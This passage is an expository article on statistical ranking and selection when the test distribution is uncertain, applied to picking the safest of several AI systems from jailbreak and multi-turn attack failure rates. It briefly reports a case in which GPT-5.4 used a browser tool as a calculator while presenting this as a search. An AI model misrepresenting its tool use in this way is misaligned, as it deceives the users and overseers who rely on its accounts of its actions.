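# Ranking and selection when the evaluation distribution is uncertain

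## What a ranking from test results assumes

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding the best of several candidates from noisy measurements of their performance. The candidates can be crop varieties, drug treatments, factory layouts or language models. A procedure specifies how many measurements to take of each candidate and how to choose one from the results. Many procedures guarantee, for example, a 95% chance that the chosen candidate is the best. Every such guarantee depends on the tests resembling the conditions in which the chosen candidate will be used. A company choosing among AI systems often cannot ensure this, because nobody knows exactly which requests and attacks the system will face after release.

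*Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces the field to agricultural and clinical experiments. Experimenters could show that several grains did not all give the same yield, but they also wanted to know which was best. Paulson posed that question in 1949, and in 1954 Bechhofer published what was probably the first procedure for answering it. From the 1990s, much of the work moved to computer simulation, where runs take few resources and an analyst can do them one at a time.

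### Choosing the best of k candidates

Suppose an evaluator compares k candidates. Candidate i has a true mean performance μᵢ, which the evaluator can't observe. The evaluator sees only the scores from individual trials, called test runs, which vary around μᵢ. After some number of runs, the evaluator picks the candidate with the best average score. The *probability of correct selection* is the chance, over all possible results of the runs, that this candidate has the best true mean.

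No procedure that fixes its number of runs in advance can guarantee a 95% probability of selecting the best candidate for every possible set of means. If the two leading candidates are almost equal, it will choose the better one only about half the time. Bechhofer's remedy was an *indifference zone* of width δ, the smallest difference in performance that the decision-maker considers worth detecting. The guarantee then applies only where the best candidate leads all the others by more than δ.

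His procedure assumes that results follow a normal distribution with the same known variance σ² for every candidate. The evaluator takes

n = 2h²σ²/δ²

runs of each candidate, rounded up, and picks the best average. The constant h grows with the number of candidates and with the confidence demanded. (Formally, it is the 1 − α quantile of the largest of k − 1 standard normal variables with pairwise correlation 1/2, where 1 − α is the promised probability.) The formula comes from the hardest case the guarantee has to cover, in which every rival sits exactly δ behind the best. If n is large enough there, it is large enough everywhere else in the range.

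The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of δ, so halving δ quadruples it. For three candidates and 95% confidence, h is about 1.92. A pass-or-fail test with a failure rate near 10% has a variance of about 0.09, so detecting a lead of two percentage points takes roughly 1,650 runs per candidate, and detecting a lead of half a point takes about 26,400.

When several candidates lie within δ of the best, Bechhofer's procedure still picks one of these good candidates with the promised probability. Hong and colleagues point to other procedures of this kind that do not, so this stronger guarantee needs a separate proof.

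Later designs don't assume that the variance is known and the same for every candidate. Kim and Nelson's 2001 procedure starts with a small batch of runs to estimate the variances, then adds one run at a time to each surviving candidate and eliminates any whose average falls too far behind. Like Bechhofer's, it is a *fixed-confidence* design (Hong and colleagues write "fixed-precision"), meaning that the evaluator first chooses the probability of a correct selection, then runs as many tests as the procedure needs to achieve it.

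A *fixed-budget* design instead starts with a set number of runs, say 10,000. The evaluator must allocate them well, usually by giving few to the clear losers and many to the close contenders. Such a design generally doesn't guarantee any particular probability of selecting the best candidate. The usual argument for it is consistency, meaning that the choice converges on the best candidate as the budget grows without limit.

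### From simulated systems to language models

The vocabulary applies almost unchanged to AI evaluation. In the simulation column below, an analyst wants to know how many customers a service point should admit at once.

| Term | In a simulation study | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate (also alternative, design, solution or arm) | One admission limit | One model or configuration |
| Test run (also replication or pull) | One run of the simulated service point | One scored trial on one input |
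| Input distribution | Probabilities of arrival and service times | Probabilities of prompts, tasks or attacks |
| Input data | Records of real arrivals and services | Deployment logs |
| Mean performance | Expected hourly profit | Expected failure rate |

Machine-learning researchers call this task best-arm identification, after the problem of finding which slot machine in a row pays most. They have recently applied it to language models to reduce the cost of evaluation. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite a leaderboard for which comparing nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Within a fixed budget of model calls, their method repeatedly selects the model whose average could still plausibly be the highest and scores it on examples it has not yet answered. It predicts the missing scores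 and applies a correction that removes the bias from bad predictions. To find the best model 95% of the time, it needed up to 46% fewer calls than an established bandit algorithm.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) similarly allocates a budget of human judgements. In one version, a model's probability of receiving the next judgement varies inversely with its current rank. In the fixed-confidence setting, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) covers models that differ in price as well as quality. It compares them in pairs and assumes that one model beats each of the others. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) calls the probability of correct selection the "identification probability".

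All of this work needs a definition of the truly best model, and that definition depends on the choice of inputs. Tolochinsky and colleagues define a model's true mean as its average score over the examples in a fixed benchmark. Zouhar and colleagues define the true ranking as the one that would result from evaluating every model on every test item. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) starts from "a target application or data distribution" and looks for the best model on a given pool of queries. These definitions are good, and the methods can be correct relative to them. But a 95% chance of finding the best model on a benchmark is a 95% chance of finding the best model for deployment only if the same model is best in both.

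### Sampling noise and input uncertainty

Simulation researchers met this difficulty early because a simulation needs input distributions. To simulate a queue, an analyst has to supply arrival and service times, and usually fits their distributions to a limited set of records. In 1993 Barton and Schruben applied the bootstrap to this problem. They redrew the records at random with replacement, ran the simulation on each redrawn set, and measured how much the results varied. Their work concerned the performance of a single system. Later work addressed selection among several systems, and by 2015 Song and colleagues were studying how errors in the input distribution affect indifference-zone procedures.

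Barton, Lam and Song (2018), in *Revisiting Direct Bootstrap Resampling for Input Model Uncertainty*, write the result of a single run as a sum. Let F be the true input distribution, F̂ the one used in testing, and η(·) a candidate's mean performance under a given distribution. Then

result of one run = η(F) + [η(F̂) − η(F)] + ε.

The first term is what the evaluator wants to know. The last, ε, is *sampling noise*, which differs from run to run, has mean zero, and shrinks in the average as runs accumulate. The bracket is the error from testing on F̂ instead of F. It is the same in every run, so averaging does not reduce it. *Input uncertainty* means not knowing F, and hence not knowing the size of the bracket. The *Introductory Tutorial* on simulation optimisation by He and Song stresses that this uncertainty persists even with infinite simulation effort, unless further data improve the input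 distribution.

The error from fitting input distributions can be large even with a respectable amount of data. Barton and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment on queues with limited capacity, in which analysts' intervals for the expected waiting time should have contained the true value 90% of the time. When the distributions were fitted to 500 real observations and the analysts made no allowance for fitting error, the intervals contained the true value no more than 20% of the time.

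That experiment estimates one number, while He and Song show the effect on a choice. In their example, a service point earns a fee for each customer served and pays for each customer's waiting, and the analyst has to choose a capacity between 5 and 11. With an arrival rate of 1.1 and a mean service time of 1.4, the best capacity is 6, but other capacities are best at other nearby values. An analyst who estimates one of those values from their records will choose the wrong capacity, however carefully they run the simulation.

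### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer measures how often each of three candidate systems, A, B and C, gives a harmful answer. The inputs fall into three categories: direct requests for harmful material, jailbreak templates (ready-made text wrapped around a request to get past a refusal) and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker works towards the goal over several messages.

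| Invented failure rates, in percent | Direct requests | Jailbreak templates | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A candidate's mean failure rate is the sum, over the categories, of the category's share of the inputs times the candidate's rate in that category:

μᵢ = Σ (share of category c) × (failure rate of candidate i in category c).

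Take the rates in the table as exact, so that sampling noise plays no part. If 70% of inputs are direct requests, 20% templates and 10% multi-turn attacks, A's mean is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.6%. With shares of 20%, 20% and 60% the order reverses:

| Invented mean failure rates, in percent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Shares 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 19.6 | 11.0 | 10 |

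A much smaller change than that is enough to move A out of first place. If templates stay at 20% of inputs and multi-turn attacks replace direct requests, each percentage point replaced adds 0.28 points to A's mean, 0.09 to B's and nothing to C's. B overtakes A once multi-turn attacks pass about 14.7% of inputs, and C overtakes B at about 48.9%. A developer who estimates the multi-turn share at 10% when it is really 15% will therefore choose A when B is better.

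An error in the input distribution does not always upset a ranking, though. *Selection of the Most Probable Best* (2022) concentrates on the case in which all candidates share one input distribution, as they do here, and in that case an error can cancel out of the comparison. He and Song give the condition: if a change in the inputs moves every candidate's mean by the same amount, the differences between candidates stay put. Had a shift towards multi-turn attacks raised all three failure rates equally, the developer would have misjudged how safe each system was and still chosen correctly. The trouble in the example comes from A being so much more sensitive to that shift than B or C. (What "best" ought to mean when the shares are unknown is a separate question, with several competing answers.)

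### Three ways to get the inputs wrong

The example so far has only one kind of error, *wrong shares of known categories*. This is the mildest of the three kinds, because an evaluator who has kept the results separate by category can recompute every mean from better estimates of the shares without running new tests.

Deployment logs are the obvious source of better estimates of the shares. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. To measure how changing traffic affects such a forecast, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and again on conversations from its own period. If everything else in the test had matched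 production, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That figure includes changes in what the conversations contained as well as in how common each type was.

Their worst miss was far larger. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser tool as a calculator while passing this off as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the rate in production was 35.2. They think the main cause was a test environment that did not match the production one. Correcting the input distribution would not fix this, because the fault was in how the test was run rather than in the choice of inputs.

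The second kind of error is *wrong content within a category*. The shares are right, but the test prompts labelled "direct requests" differ from the direct requests that people really send. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that, on prompts with no jailbreak applied, the rate of unsafe responses was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content, so the overall rate for direct requests depends heavily on which hazards the test includes. With jailbreaks applied, the rates varied less, from 14.78% to 22.66%. These figures pool the systems under test, so they cannot show whether a different mix of hazards would reorder them. In the invented example, suppose real direct requests are somewhat harder than the test versions, and A fails on 4% of them instead of 2% while B stays at 5%. A's mean then rises to 7.0% and B takes the lead at 6.5%, although no share has changed.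 Splitting the category more finely would turn this into an error of shares, provided that the test includes some prompts of each finer type.

The last kind is *a category missing altogether*. Suppose, in another invented example, that 5% of real inputs are attacks hidden in documents the system reads, and that the developer tested none of them. Under the first set of shares, A leads B by 0.9 points on the other 95% of inputs. A stays ahead overall only if its failure rate on the hidden attacks is less than 17.1 points above B's, and the developer has no data on either rate.

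Test results can omit categories for ordinary reasons. The MLCommons results omit one class of attack, content framing and deception, because of a limitation in the evaluator that scored the answers. Williams and colleagues had logs of about 1.3 million real conversations, but their ChatGPT sample excludes enterprise customers, API traffic and any conversation with a file attached. They also acknowledge that their method can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million will probably not contain it.

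Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured the errors such a gap can cause. They replaced OpenAI's private logs with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and predicted misbehaviour rates for recent OpenAI models. On average, the predictions for three GPT-5-series models came within roughly a factor of three of the production rates, which is surprisingly good for data that old. But six of the categories they tracked occur mostly in agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and the errors for those six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains very little agentic work, and reweighting its conversations cannot add more.

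## Why more test runs cannot correct a wrong test distribution

More runs do not remove input uncertainty, but it changes a ranking only when it affects the candidates unequally. If the wrong inputs lower the best candidate's score by five points and its nearest rival's by one, the evaluator may well pick the rival, and further runs will only make the evaluator more confident in that choice.

### The shared error and the interaction

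Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, separate the part of the error that all candidates share from the part that differs between them, in a model of a single test result. All candidates face the same true input distribution F, and the evaluator tests them all on the same estimate F̂, which comes from a finite sample of input data. One run of candidate i then gives

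result = μᵢ + γ + β(F̂) + dᵢ(F̂) + ε.

The first term, μᵢ, is the candidate's true mean under F, and ε is sampling noise. The three terms between μᵢ and ε add up to the error from testing on F̂ instead of F.

The bias γ is the average of that error over all the input datasets the evaluator might have collected. It can be nonzero even when F̂ is right on average, because a simulation's output is usually a nonlinear function of its inputs. In a busy queue, for instance, overestimating the arrival rate by 10% adds more waiting time than underestimating it by 10% removes. Song and colleagues assume that γ is the same for every candidate, which they admit is not strictly true.

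The shared error β(F̂) is the shift that F̂ causes equally in all candidates. The interaction dᵢ(F̂) is the additional shift specific to candidate i, which Song and colleagues write as (μβ)ᵢ. The interactions sum to zero across the candidates because β(F̂) is the average shift across candidates.

Subtracting one candidate's average from another's removes γ and β(F̂):

average of i − average of j = (μᵢ − μⱼ) + (dᵢ − dⱼ) + remaining noise.

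The shared error does not affect the order, however large it is. More runs do not remove the difference between the interactions. The evaluator also cannot estimate that difference from the test results, which give only the sum of the true difference and the interaction difference.

In the invented example, the true shares are 70% direct requests, 20% jailbreak templates and 10% multi-turn attacks. Suppose the developer estimates them from 50 logged cases, which by chance include 32 direct requests, 10 templates and 8 multi-turn attacks. The developer then tests with shares of 64%, 20% and 16%. The bias is zero here because the mean failure rate is a weighted sum of the shares.

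| Invented failure rates, in percent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.60 | 6.50 | 10.00 |
| Shared error | +0.74 | +0.74 | +0.74 |
| Interaction | +0.94 | −0.20 | −0.74 |
| Mean under the estimated shares | 7.28 | 7.04 | 10.00 |

The shared error alone would have left A ahead by 0.9 points. The interactions lower A's score by 1.14 points relative to B's, so B leads by 0.24. A developer who stops after a few hundred runs might still pick A by chance, but one who continues to a million will almost certainly pick B.

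### What happens to the indifference-zone guarantee

Once the estimate F̂ is fixed, adding more runs moves the probability of correct selection toward 100% if the best candidate under F is also the best under F̂, and toward zero if it is not. The indifference-zone guarantee therefore fails for some estimates of F, no matter how many runs the evaluator makes.

Song and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee instead. They average the probability of correct selection over all the estimates F̂ that the input data might have produced. An average of 95% means that, if many evaluators each collected their own data and ran their own tests, 95% of them would choose correctly.

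To work out when this is achievable, they assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same variance σ² for every candidate, and that the interactions are also normal. Let 2ω² be the variance of the difference between two candidates' interactions. With N runs per candidate, input uncertainty has the effect of replacing σ²/N, the noise variance of an average, with σ²/N + ω². Extra runs reduce the first part to nothing and leave the second. Rearranging their bound into the form of Bechhofer's formula gives

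N = 2h²σ² / (δ² − δₘᵢₙ²), where δₘᵢₙ = √2 · h · ω.

As δ falls towards δₘᵢₙ, the number of runs needed grows without limit. At or below δₘᵢₙ, no number of runs can support the guarantee, so the evaluator has to either accept a larger indifference zone or promise a lower probability.

If ω is half a percentage point (an invented figure), then with three candidates, 95% confidence and a noise variance of 0.09, as in the earlier calculation, δₘᵢₙ is about 1.4 points. Detecting a lead of two points then takes about 3,050 runs per candidate instead of 1,650. Detecting a lead of half a point, which took 26,400 runs when the input distribution was correct, becomes impossible. An evaluator who assumes the distribution is correct and makes only 1,650 runs will believe they can reliably detect a lead of two points, but the smallest lead they can reliably detect is √(δ² + δₘᵢₙ²), or about 2.4 points.

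The floor, δₘᵢₙ, also rises with the number of candidates, because each additional candidate adds another chance that an interaction will put the wrong candidate first. At 95% confidence, the floor is 2.33ω for two candidates, 2.71ω for three and 3.42ω for ten.

Simulation analysts often use the same random numbers for every candidate, so that luck affects them all similarly and the differences between them are less noisy. In AI evaluation, the counterpart is scoring all the systems on the same prompts. Song and colleagues show that sharing random numbers reduces the runs needed to reach a given average probability but does not lower δₘᵢₙ.

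Song and colleagues stress a drawback of these results. Planning for rivals exactly δ behind the best only adds some unnecessary runs when the input distribution is right. But when the distribution is uncertain, it can lead the evaluator to conclude that no guarantee is possible, even if the best candidate leads by far more than δₘᵢₙ and would nearly always win.

Song and colleagues examined whether procedures that eliminate candidates one at a time would do better, because these procedures respond to the actual gaps between candidates. In Kim and Nelson's procedure, the running total of score differences between the best candidate and a rival drifts in the best candidate's favour at a rate set by its true lead. An interaction that favours the best candidate speeds up this drift, so the procedure reaches the right answer sooner. An interaction that favours the rival slows the drift, which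 may then be too weak for the guarantee to hold. If that interaction is larger than the true lead, the drift reverses and the procedure tends to eliminate the best candidate.

Song and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the boundary at which a candidate drops out. Normally the boundary narrows as runs accumulate, so the procedure must end. But when interactions are large, the boundary needed to achieve the promised probability can widen with every run, and the method fails. This can happen even when the true gaps are large, because the boundary still depends on δ.

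### The perturbation region

The interaction matters only if it is large enough to change which candidate leads. Wu and Zhou (2019), in *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty*, define the *perturbation region* as the set of input distributions under which the truly best candidate loses to some other. For failure rates, where lower is better, and with b as the best candidate under the true distribution, it is

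{ F′ : η_b(F′) > min η_i(F′) over all i ≠ b },

where η_i(F′) is the mean of candidate i under the distribution F′. With unlimited test runs, the evaluator chooses wrongly whenever F̂ falls inside this region. The highest average probability of correct selection that test runs can buy is therefore one minus the probability that F̂ lands there.

*Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (Song and Nelson, 2019) compares four policies for restocking a warehouse. All of them reorder when stock falls below 20 units, and they refill to 50, 55, 60 or 65. True demand averages 26 units a day, and at that level refilling to 55 has the lowest expected cost. An analyst who estimates demand at 25 or 27 still picks 55. At 24 the cheapest policy is 50, and at 28 it is 60, so both of those estimates lie in the perturbation region. Refilling to 65 is never the cheapest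 at any of the five demand levels, so the analyst can rule it out without knowing the true demand. Procedures that return a set of candidates are based on this observation.

In the invented example, A is the best under the true shares, and B always overtakes it before C does. A loses when

19 × (multi-turn share) > 3 − (template share).

With no templates, A loses once multi-turn attacks exceed 15.8% of inputs. This threshold is 14.7% when templates are 20% of inputs, as found earlier, and 11.1% when all other inputs are templates. The true multi-turn share of 10% is only a few points below the range where A loses.

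### How often the developer chooses B

If the choice is between A and B, test runs are unlimited, and the n logged cases are a random sample of real traffic, how likely is an estimate from those cases to fall in the region?

B's failure rate minus A's is +3 points on direct requests, +2 on templates and −16 on multi-turn attacks. The estimated gap is the average of these numbers over the logged cases. Its expected value is the true gap,

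0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−16) = 0.9 points,

and the variance contributed by a single case is

0.7 × 3² + 0.2 × 2² + 0.1 × 16² − 0.9² ≈ 31.9.

The estimated gap therefore has a variance of about 31.9/n. The developer picks B whenever the estimate falls below zero, and the normal approximation gives the probability of this choice.

| Logged cases (invented example) | Standard error of the gap, in points | Probability of choosing B |
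|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.13 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.80 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.56 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.40 | 1% |

The approximation is fairly accurate given how skewed the numbers are. An exact calculation gives about 12% for 50 cases and 1.6% for 200. With 50 cases, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the log contains eight or more multi-turn attacks, when the expected number is five.

These probabilities are lower bounds. Sampling noise will usually make a developer do worse, and ten times as many test runs would bring the developer closer to the bound but not below it. In terms of the indifference zone, a developer with 50 logged cases can detect a gap of 1.3 points with 95% average probability, and one with 200 cases can detect a gap of 0.66 points. The true gap of 0.9 points lies between the two.

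The developer could lower the floor by logging more cases, and some procedures divide a budget between gathering input data and running tests. But sometimes no more data are available before the decision is due, as in Song and Nelson's example of planning supplies for a natural disaster.

### Returning a set of candidates

With the data fixed, an evaluator can still make a reliable statement by selecting a set of candidates instead of a single winner. Subset selection, which Gupta introduced in 1956, keeps every candidate whose average is within a certain margin of the highest average. The margin is chosen to guarantee a specified probability that the set includes the true best candidate. If the candidates are hard to tell apart, the evaluator can see this from the large size of the set.

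In 2013, Corlu and Biller adapted this idea to uncertain inputs, using a normal approximation for the error in the estimated parameters of the input distribution. According to Song and Nelson, this version assumes that the best candidate leads by at least δ. It also shares a problem with the indifference-zone procedures, because δ has a minimum that the user does not know and that grows with input uncertainty.

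Corlu and Biller (2015), in *Subset Selection for Simulations Accounting for Input Uncertainty*, replaced the approximation with repeated sampling. For each candidate, the analyst draws a set of input parameters that is plausible given the data, makes a batch of runs with it, repeats this for many draws, and averages the batches. The spread between batches, which reflects both sampling noise and uncertainty about the parameters, determines the margin.

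Corlu and Biller compared their rule with one that treats the estimated parameters as correct, using 40 designs for an inventory of two products. The best design had a 98% chance of meeting all demand, the worst had 58%, and the rest were evenly spaced between them. The analyst had only 10 or 30 past observations of demand and wanted the selected set to include the best design at least 90% of the time. Corlu and Biller repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

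| Past observations | Runs per batch | Best design kept, ignoring input uncertainty | Best design kept, new rule | Average set size, ignoring | Average set size, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74.8% | 78.5% | 2.51 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 30 | 61.8% | 70.0% | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 58.8% | 67.4% | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 30 | 10 | 93.8% | 79.2% | 2.30 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 30 | 91.2% | 79.8% | 1.50 | 1.12 |
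| 30 | 100 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 1.28 | 1.11 |

Extra runs made the rule that ignores input uncertainty perform worse. With 10 observations, increasing the runs from 10 to 100 lowered its success rate from 74.8% to 58.8%. The extra runs narrowed the margin around averages that were already inaccurate, so the rule excluded the best design more often.

The new rule did better when data were scarcest, and it returned smaller sets. With 10 observations and 10 runs, its set contained only the best design 53.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the older rule. But it never reached the 90% target, and with 30 observations and 10 or 30 runs, it excluded the best design more often than the rule that ignored the problem.

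Song and Nelson's account suggests that, with enough runs, Corlu and Biller's rule can narrow the set to one candidate even when the data are poor. The rule compares candidates by their average performance over the plausible parameters, which can differ from their performance under the true ones. More runs let the analyst estimate those averages as precisely as they like, so eventually only the candidate with the best average may remain. Choosing that candidate may be sensible, but it may not perform best under the true parameters.

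### Using the fact that candidates share their input data

Song and Nelson keep the true best as the target and try to make the margins as narrow as the data allow. Using the same input data for every candidate shifts each candidate's mean, which they call the *common-input-data effect*. These shifts are correlated because they come from the same errors in one estimate. The correlation can make differences between candidates much more certain than the means themselves.

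In the invented example, the variance of the estimated mean is about 68.6/n for A and 7.7/n for B. If the developer had estimated the shares for A and B from separate logs of the same size, the variance of the gap between the two means would be the sum, 76.3/n. With one shared log, it is 31.9/n. At 50 cases, the probability of choosing B would be 23% with separate logs, against 13% with a shared one. The shared log doesn't remove the error entirely, because multi-turn attacks affect A about three times as strongly as B.

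Their procedure, input-output uncertainty comparisons, has these steps:

1. Estimate the parameters of the input distribution from the real observations. Run every candidate the same number of times under that estimate.
2. Measure how sensitive each candidate is to the parameters. To do this, draw many sets of parameters near the estimate, spread about as widely as the estimation error, run each candidate once at each set, and fit a linear regression to the scores.
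3. For each pair of candidates, use the difference between their sensitivities to calculate a margin for input uncertainty. Choose the margins so that they hold for all of a candidate's rivals at once with probability 1 − α₁.
4. Calculate a margin for sampling noise in the same way, with probability 1 − α₂, from the runs in step 1.
5. Add the two margins for each pair. Together they hold with probability of at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).
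6. Drop every candidate that trails some rival by more than the margin for that pair, and return the others. For every candidate, also report an interval for the difference between its true mean and the best mean among the rest.

The saving from shared data comes in step 3. Let sᵢ and sⱼ be the sensitivities of two candidates, written as vectors with one entry per parameter, and let Σ/m be the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates from m observations. The variance of the input error in their difference is approximately

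(sᵢ − sⱼ)ᵀ Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ) / m.

Two candidates with equal sensitivities have no input error in their difference, and their margin covers sampling noise alone.

Applied to the unlucky log of 50 cases with unlimited runs, the rule keeps A, which the developer would otherwise have discarded. The standard error of the gap between A and B, calculated from the logged shares, is 0.97 points. A margin of 1.96 standard errors, or 1.9 points, is enough to cover a candidate's two rivals jointly with 95% probability. B leads A by only 0.24 points, so both stay. B leads C by 2.96 points, more than the 0.9-point margin for that pair, so the rule drops C. The interval for A runs from 2.1 points worse than B to 1.7 points better, and A is actually 0.9 points better.

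Song and Nelson tried two versions. The *plug-in* version treats the sensitivities from step 2 as exact, while the *all-in* version widens the margins to allow for errors in them. The test problem had 23 restocking policies and three uncertain inputs: demand, delivery delay, and the fraction of each order that arrives. The best policy cost $56.28 per period, the next $56.48 and the third $63.25. Song and Nelson generated 100 or 400 observations of each input, set a target of 90%, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

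| | Ignoring input uncertainty | Plug-in | All-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 observations** | | | |
| Best policy kept | 58.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of policies kept | 1.03 | 1.82 | 7.30 |
| All 23 intervals correct | 23.5% | 87.4% | 100% |
| **400 observations** | | | |
| Best policy kept | 66.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of policies kept | 1.09 | 1.84 | 3.27 |
| All 23 intervals correct | 22.9% | 87.2% | 100% |

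The analyst who ignored input uncertainty nearly always named a single winner, and with 100 observations that winner was wrong about 42% of the time. With 400 observations the error rate was still about 34%, because the two leading policies differ by so little. The plug-in version usually returned only those two policies, which is about the most one could conclude from such data. Its intervals fell slightly short of the 90% target.

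The all-in version met the target by using very wide intervals, which made the set it returned rather uninformative. In the *Electronic Companion* to their paper, Song and Nelson report that with 100 observations, the average interval for the best policy ran from $62.78 worse than its closest rival to $45.45 better, on a cost of about $56. In 910 of the 1,000 repetitions, the set also included a policy that costs $34 more than the best.

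The experiment illustrates the common-input-data effect. With 400 observations, the all-in version never kept a policy that costs $72.04, but it kept one that costs $74.92 in 317 of 1,000 repetitions. The cheaper policy would otherwise be harder to rule out, but input errors affect it and the best policy in much the same way, so the variance of the input error in their difference was only 0.39. For the more expensive policy, that variance was 3.02, which widened the margin and let the policy survive more often.

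### What the guarantee requires of the data

Song and Nelson prove that their guarantee holds in the limit as the number of observations and the number of runs both grow. They assume that all candidates share the same inputs, that the analyst knows the family of the input distribution but not its parameters, and that each candidate's mean varies smoothly with those parameters. A fixed list of attack categories with unknown shares fits these assumptions well. Each candidate's mean is then exactly linear in the shares, so the developer can get the sensitivities directly from the failure rates in each category.

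The margins cover only the random error from drawing a finite sample from the right population. They do not widen if the logs come from last year's users, if the test prompts in a category differ from the real ones, or if the list lacks a category. For AI systems, these problems often cause larger errors than sampling does.

A sample can miss a rare category even when the category is on the list. In six of the 1,000 repetitions with 100 observations, every unit ordered had arrived, so the data did not show that deliveries could fall short. Song and Nelson drew new observations in those cases, which an analyst with one real data set cannot do. If a type of attack makes up 1% of traffic, a random log of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer would then estimate its share as zero, and the usual formula would assign no uncertainty to that estimate.

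Gonzalez, Milz and Song (2024), in *Nonparametric Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons*, do not need to know the distribution's family. They test each candidate on the observations themselves, weighted equally, and estimate how much its mean would change if one observation had slightly more weight. This is closer to how a developer would use a log of real prompts.

One of the two versions by Gonzalez and colleagues builds its margins from a normal approximation. In their experiments it kept the best candidate with very high probability, but the set it returned was sometimes large. The other version computes the worst difference between two candidates over all plausible reweightings of the data. It returned at most three candidates but lost the best one more often, and part of the theory behind it is only a conjecture. Both versions did better than the original procedure when that procedure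 assumed the wrong family of distributions. Neither can give weight to an input that never appeared in the data.

An evaluator who gets back a large set should look at the intervals before deciding what to do. If they are narrow, the remaining candidates perform almost equally well, and Song and Nelson suggest choosing among them by another criterion, such as a second measure of performance or a worst-case rule. If the intervals are wide, the data cannot separate the candidates, and they advise waiting for more real-world data, if possible, before choosing.

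## Describing what is unknown about deployment

A developer who has to choose before more data arrive needs to write down which input distributions are plausible. The developer can group them in an *ambiguity set*, without treating any as more likely than another, or give each one a probability. A *prior* gives these probabilities before the developer has seen any logs, and a *posterior* gives them afterwards.

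### Where each candidate wins

The developer does not need to know the distribution exactly, only which candidate is best under it. He and Song draw this as a map for their service point, colouring each combination of arrival rate and service time according to the capacity that earns most there. The invented example allows the same kind of map. Let t be the share of jailbreak templates and m the share of multi-turn attacks, with direct requests making up the rest. The mean failure rates, in percent, are

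A: 2 + 4t + 28m, B: 5 + 3t + 9m, C: 10.

As before, A is best when 19m < 3 − t. C is best when 9m > 5 − 3t, and B is best in between.

| Jailbreak templates (invented example) | A is best when multi-turn attacks are below | C is best when they are above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 55.6% |
| 20% of inputs | 14.7% | 48.9% |
| 50% of inputs | 13.2% | 38.9% |
| All inputs that are not multi-turn attacks | 11.1% | 33.3% |

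When templates make up 20% of inputs, a developer who knows only that multi-turn attacks are between 20% and 45% can safely choose B. A developer who has narrowed the multi-turn share to between 12% and 18% knows much more about deployment but still can't choose between A and B.

### Distributions that survive a test

When the inputs are numbers, such as the length of a conversation or the duration of a task, the analyst may not know which type of distribution to fit. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, build an ambiguity set for this case. The analyst fits several families of distributions to the data, then uses a goodness-of-fit test to check whether the data would be surprising if each fitted distribution were true. The analyst keeps every family that the test does not reject.

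Their example comes from a large hospital in China, where no surgeon performed a particular type of operation more than 138 times in 2014. Tests on the durations rejected neither the gamma nor the lognormal distribution. The lognormal gives more probability to very long operations, which matters because a queue's behaviour depends heavily on how often extreme service times occur.

As data accumulate, the set shrinks to the true distribution, provided that the true family was on the analyst's list. He and Song point out that if it wasn't, some error remains however much data the analyst collects. With enough data, the test will usually reject every family on the list, and the analyst can at least tell from the empty set that something is wrong. With little data, several wrong families will pass the test, so the analyst won't see the problem. Fan and colleagues also treat each family's fitted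 parameters as exact. If the data happen to contain too many short operations, every distribution in the set will have a mean that is too low.

Shares of attack categories involve no choice of family, but the developer can put whole mixes to the same kind of test. The chi-squared statistic compares the logged counts with the counts that a mix predicts:

Σ (logged − predicted)² / predicted.

With three categories, a test at the 5% level rejects any mix that scores above 5.99. The unlucky log in the invented example had 32 direct requests, 10 templates and 8 multi-turn attacks. The true mix of 70%, 20% and 10% scores 2.1 against this log, so the test does not reject it. The test also keeps a mix of 60%, 20% and 20%, which scores 0.5 and under which B is the best candidate. It rejects a mix of 20%, 20% and 60%, which scores 64.5.

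That rejection applies only to the period when the developer collected the log. If attackers start a campaign next month, last month's log is no evidence against it.

### Probabilities over the shares

For unknown shares, the usual Bayesian choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which gives a probability density to every possible mix. It has one positive number α_c for each category c, and the density of a mix with shares p_c is proportional to

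Π p_c^(α_c − 1).

These numbers behave like counts of past cases. If the developer starts from a Dirichlet prior and then logs n_c cases in category c, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet distribution, with α_c + n_c in place of α_c. The expected share of category c is

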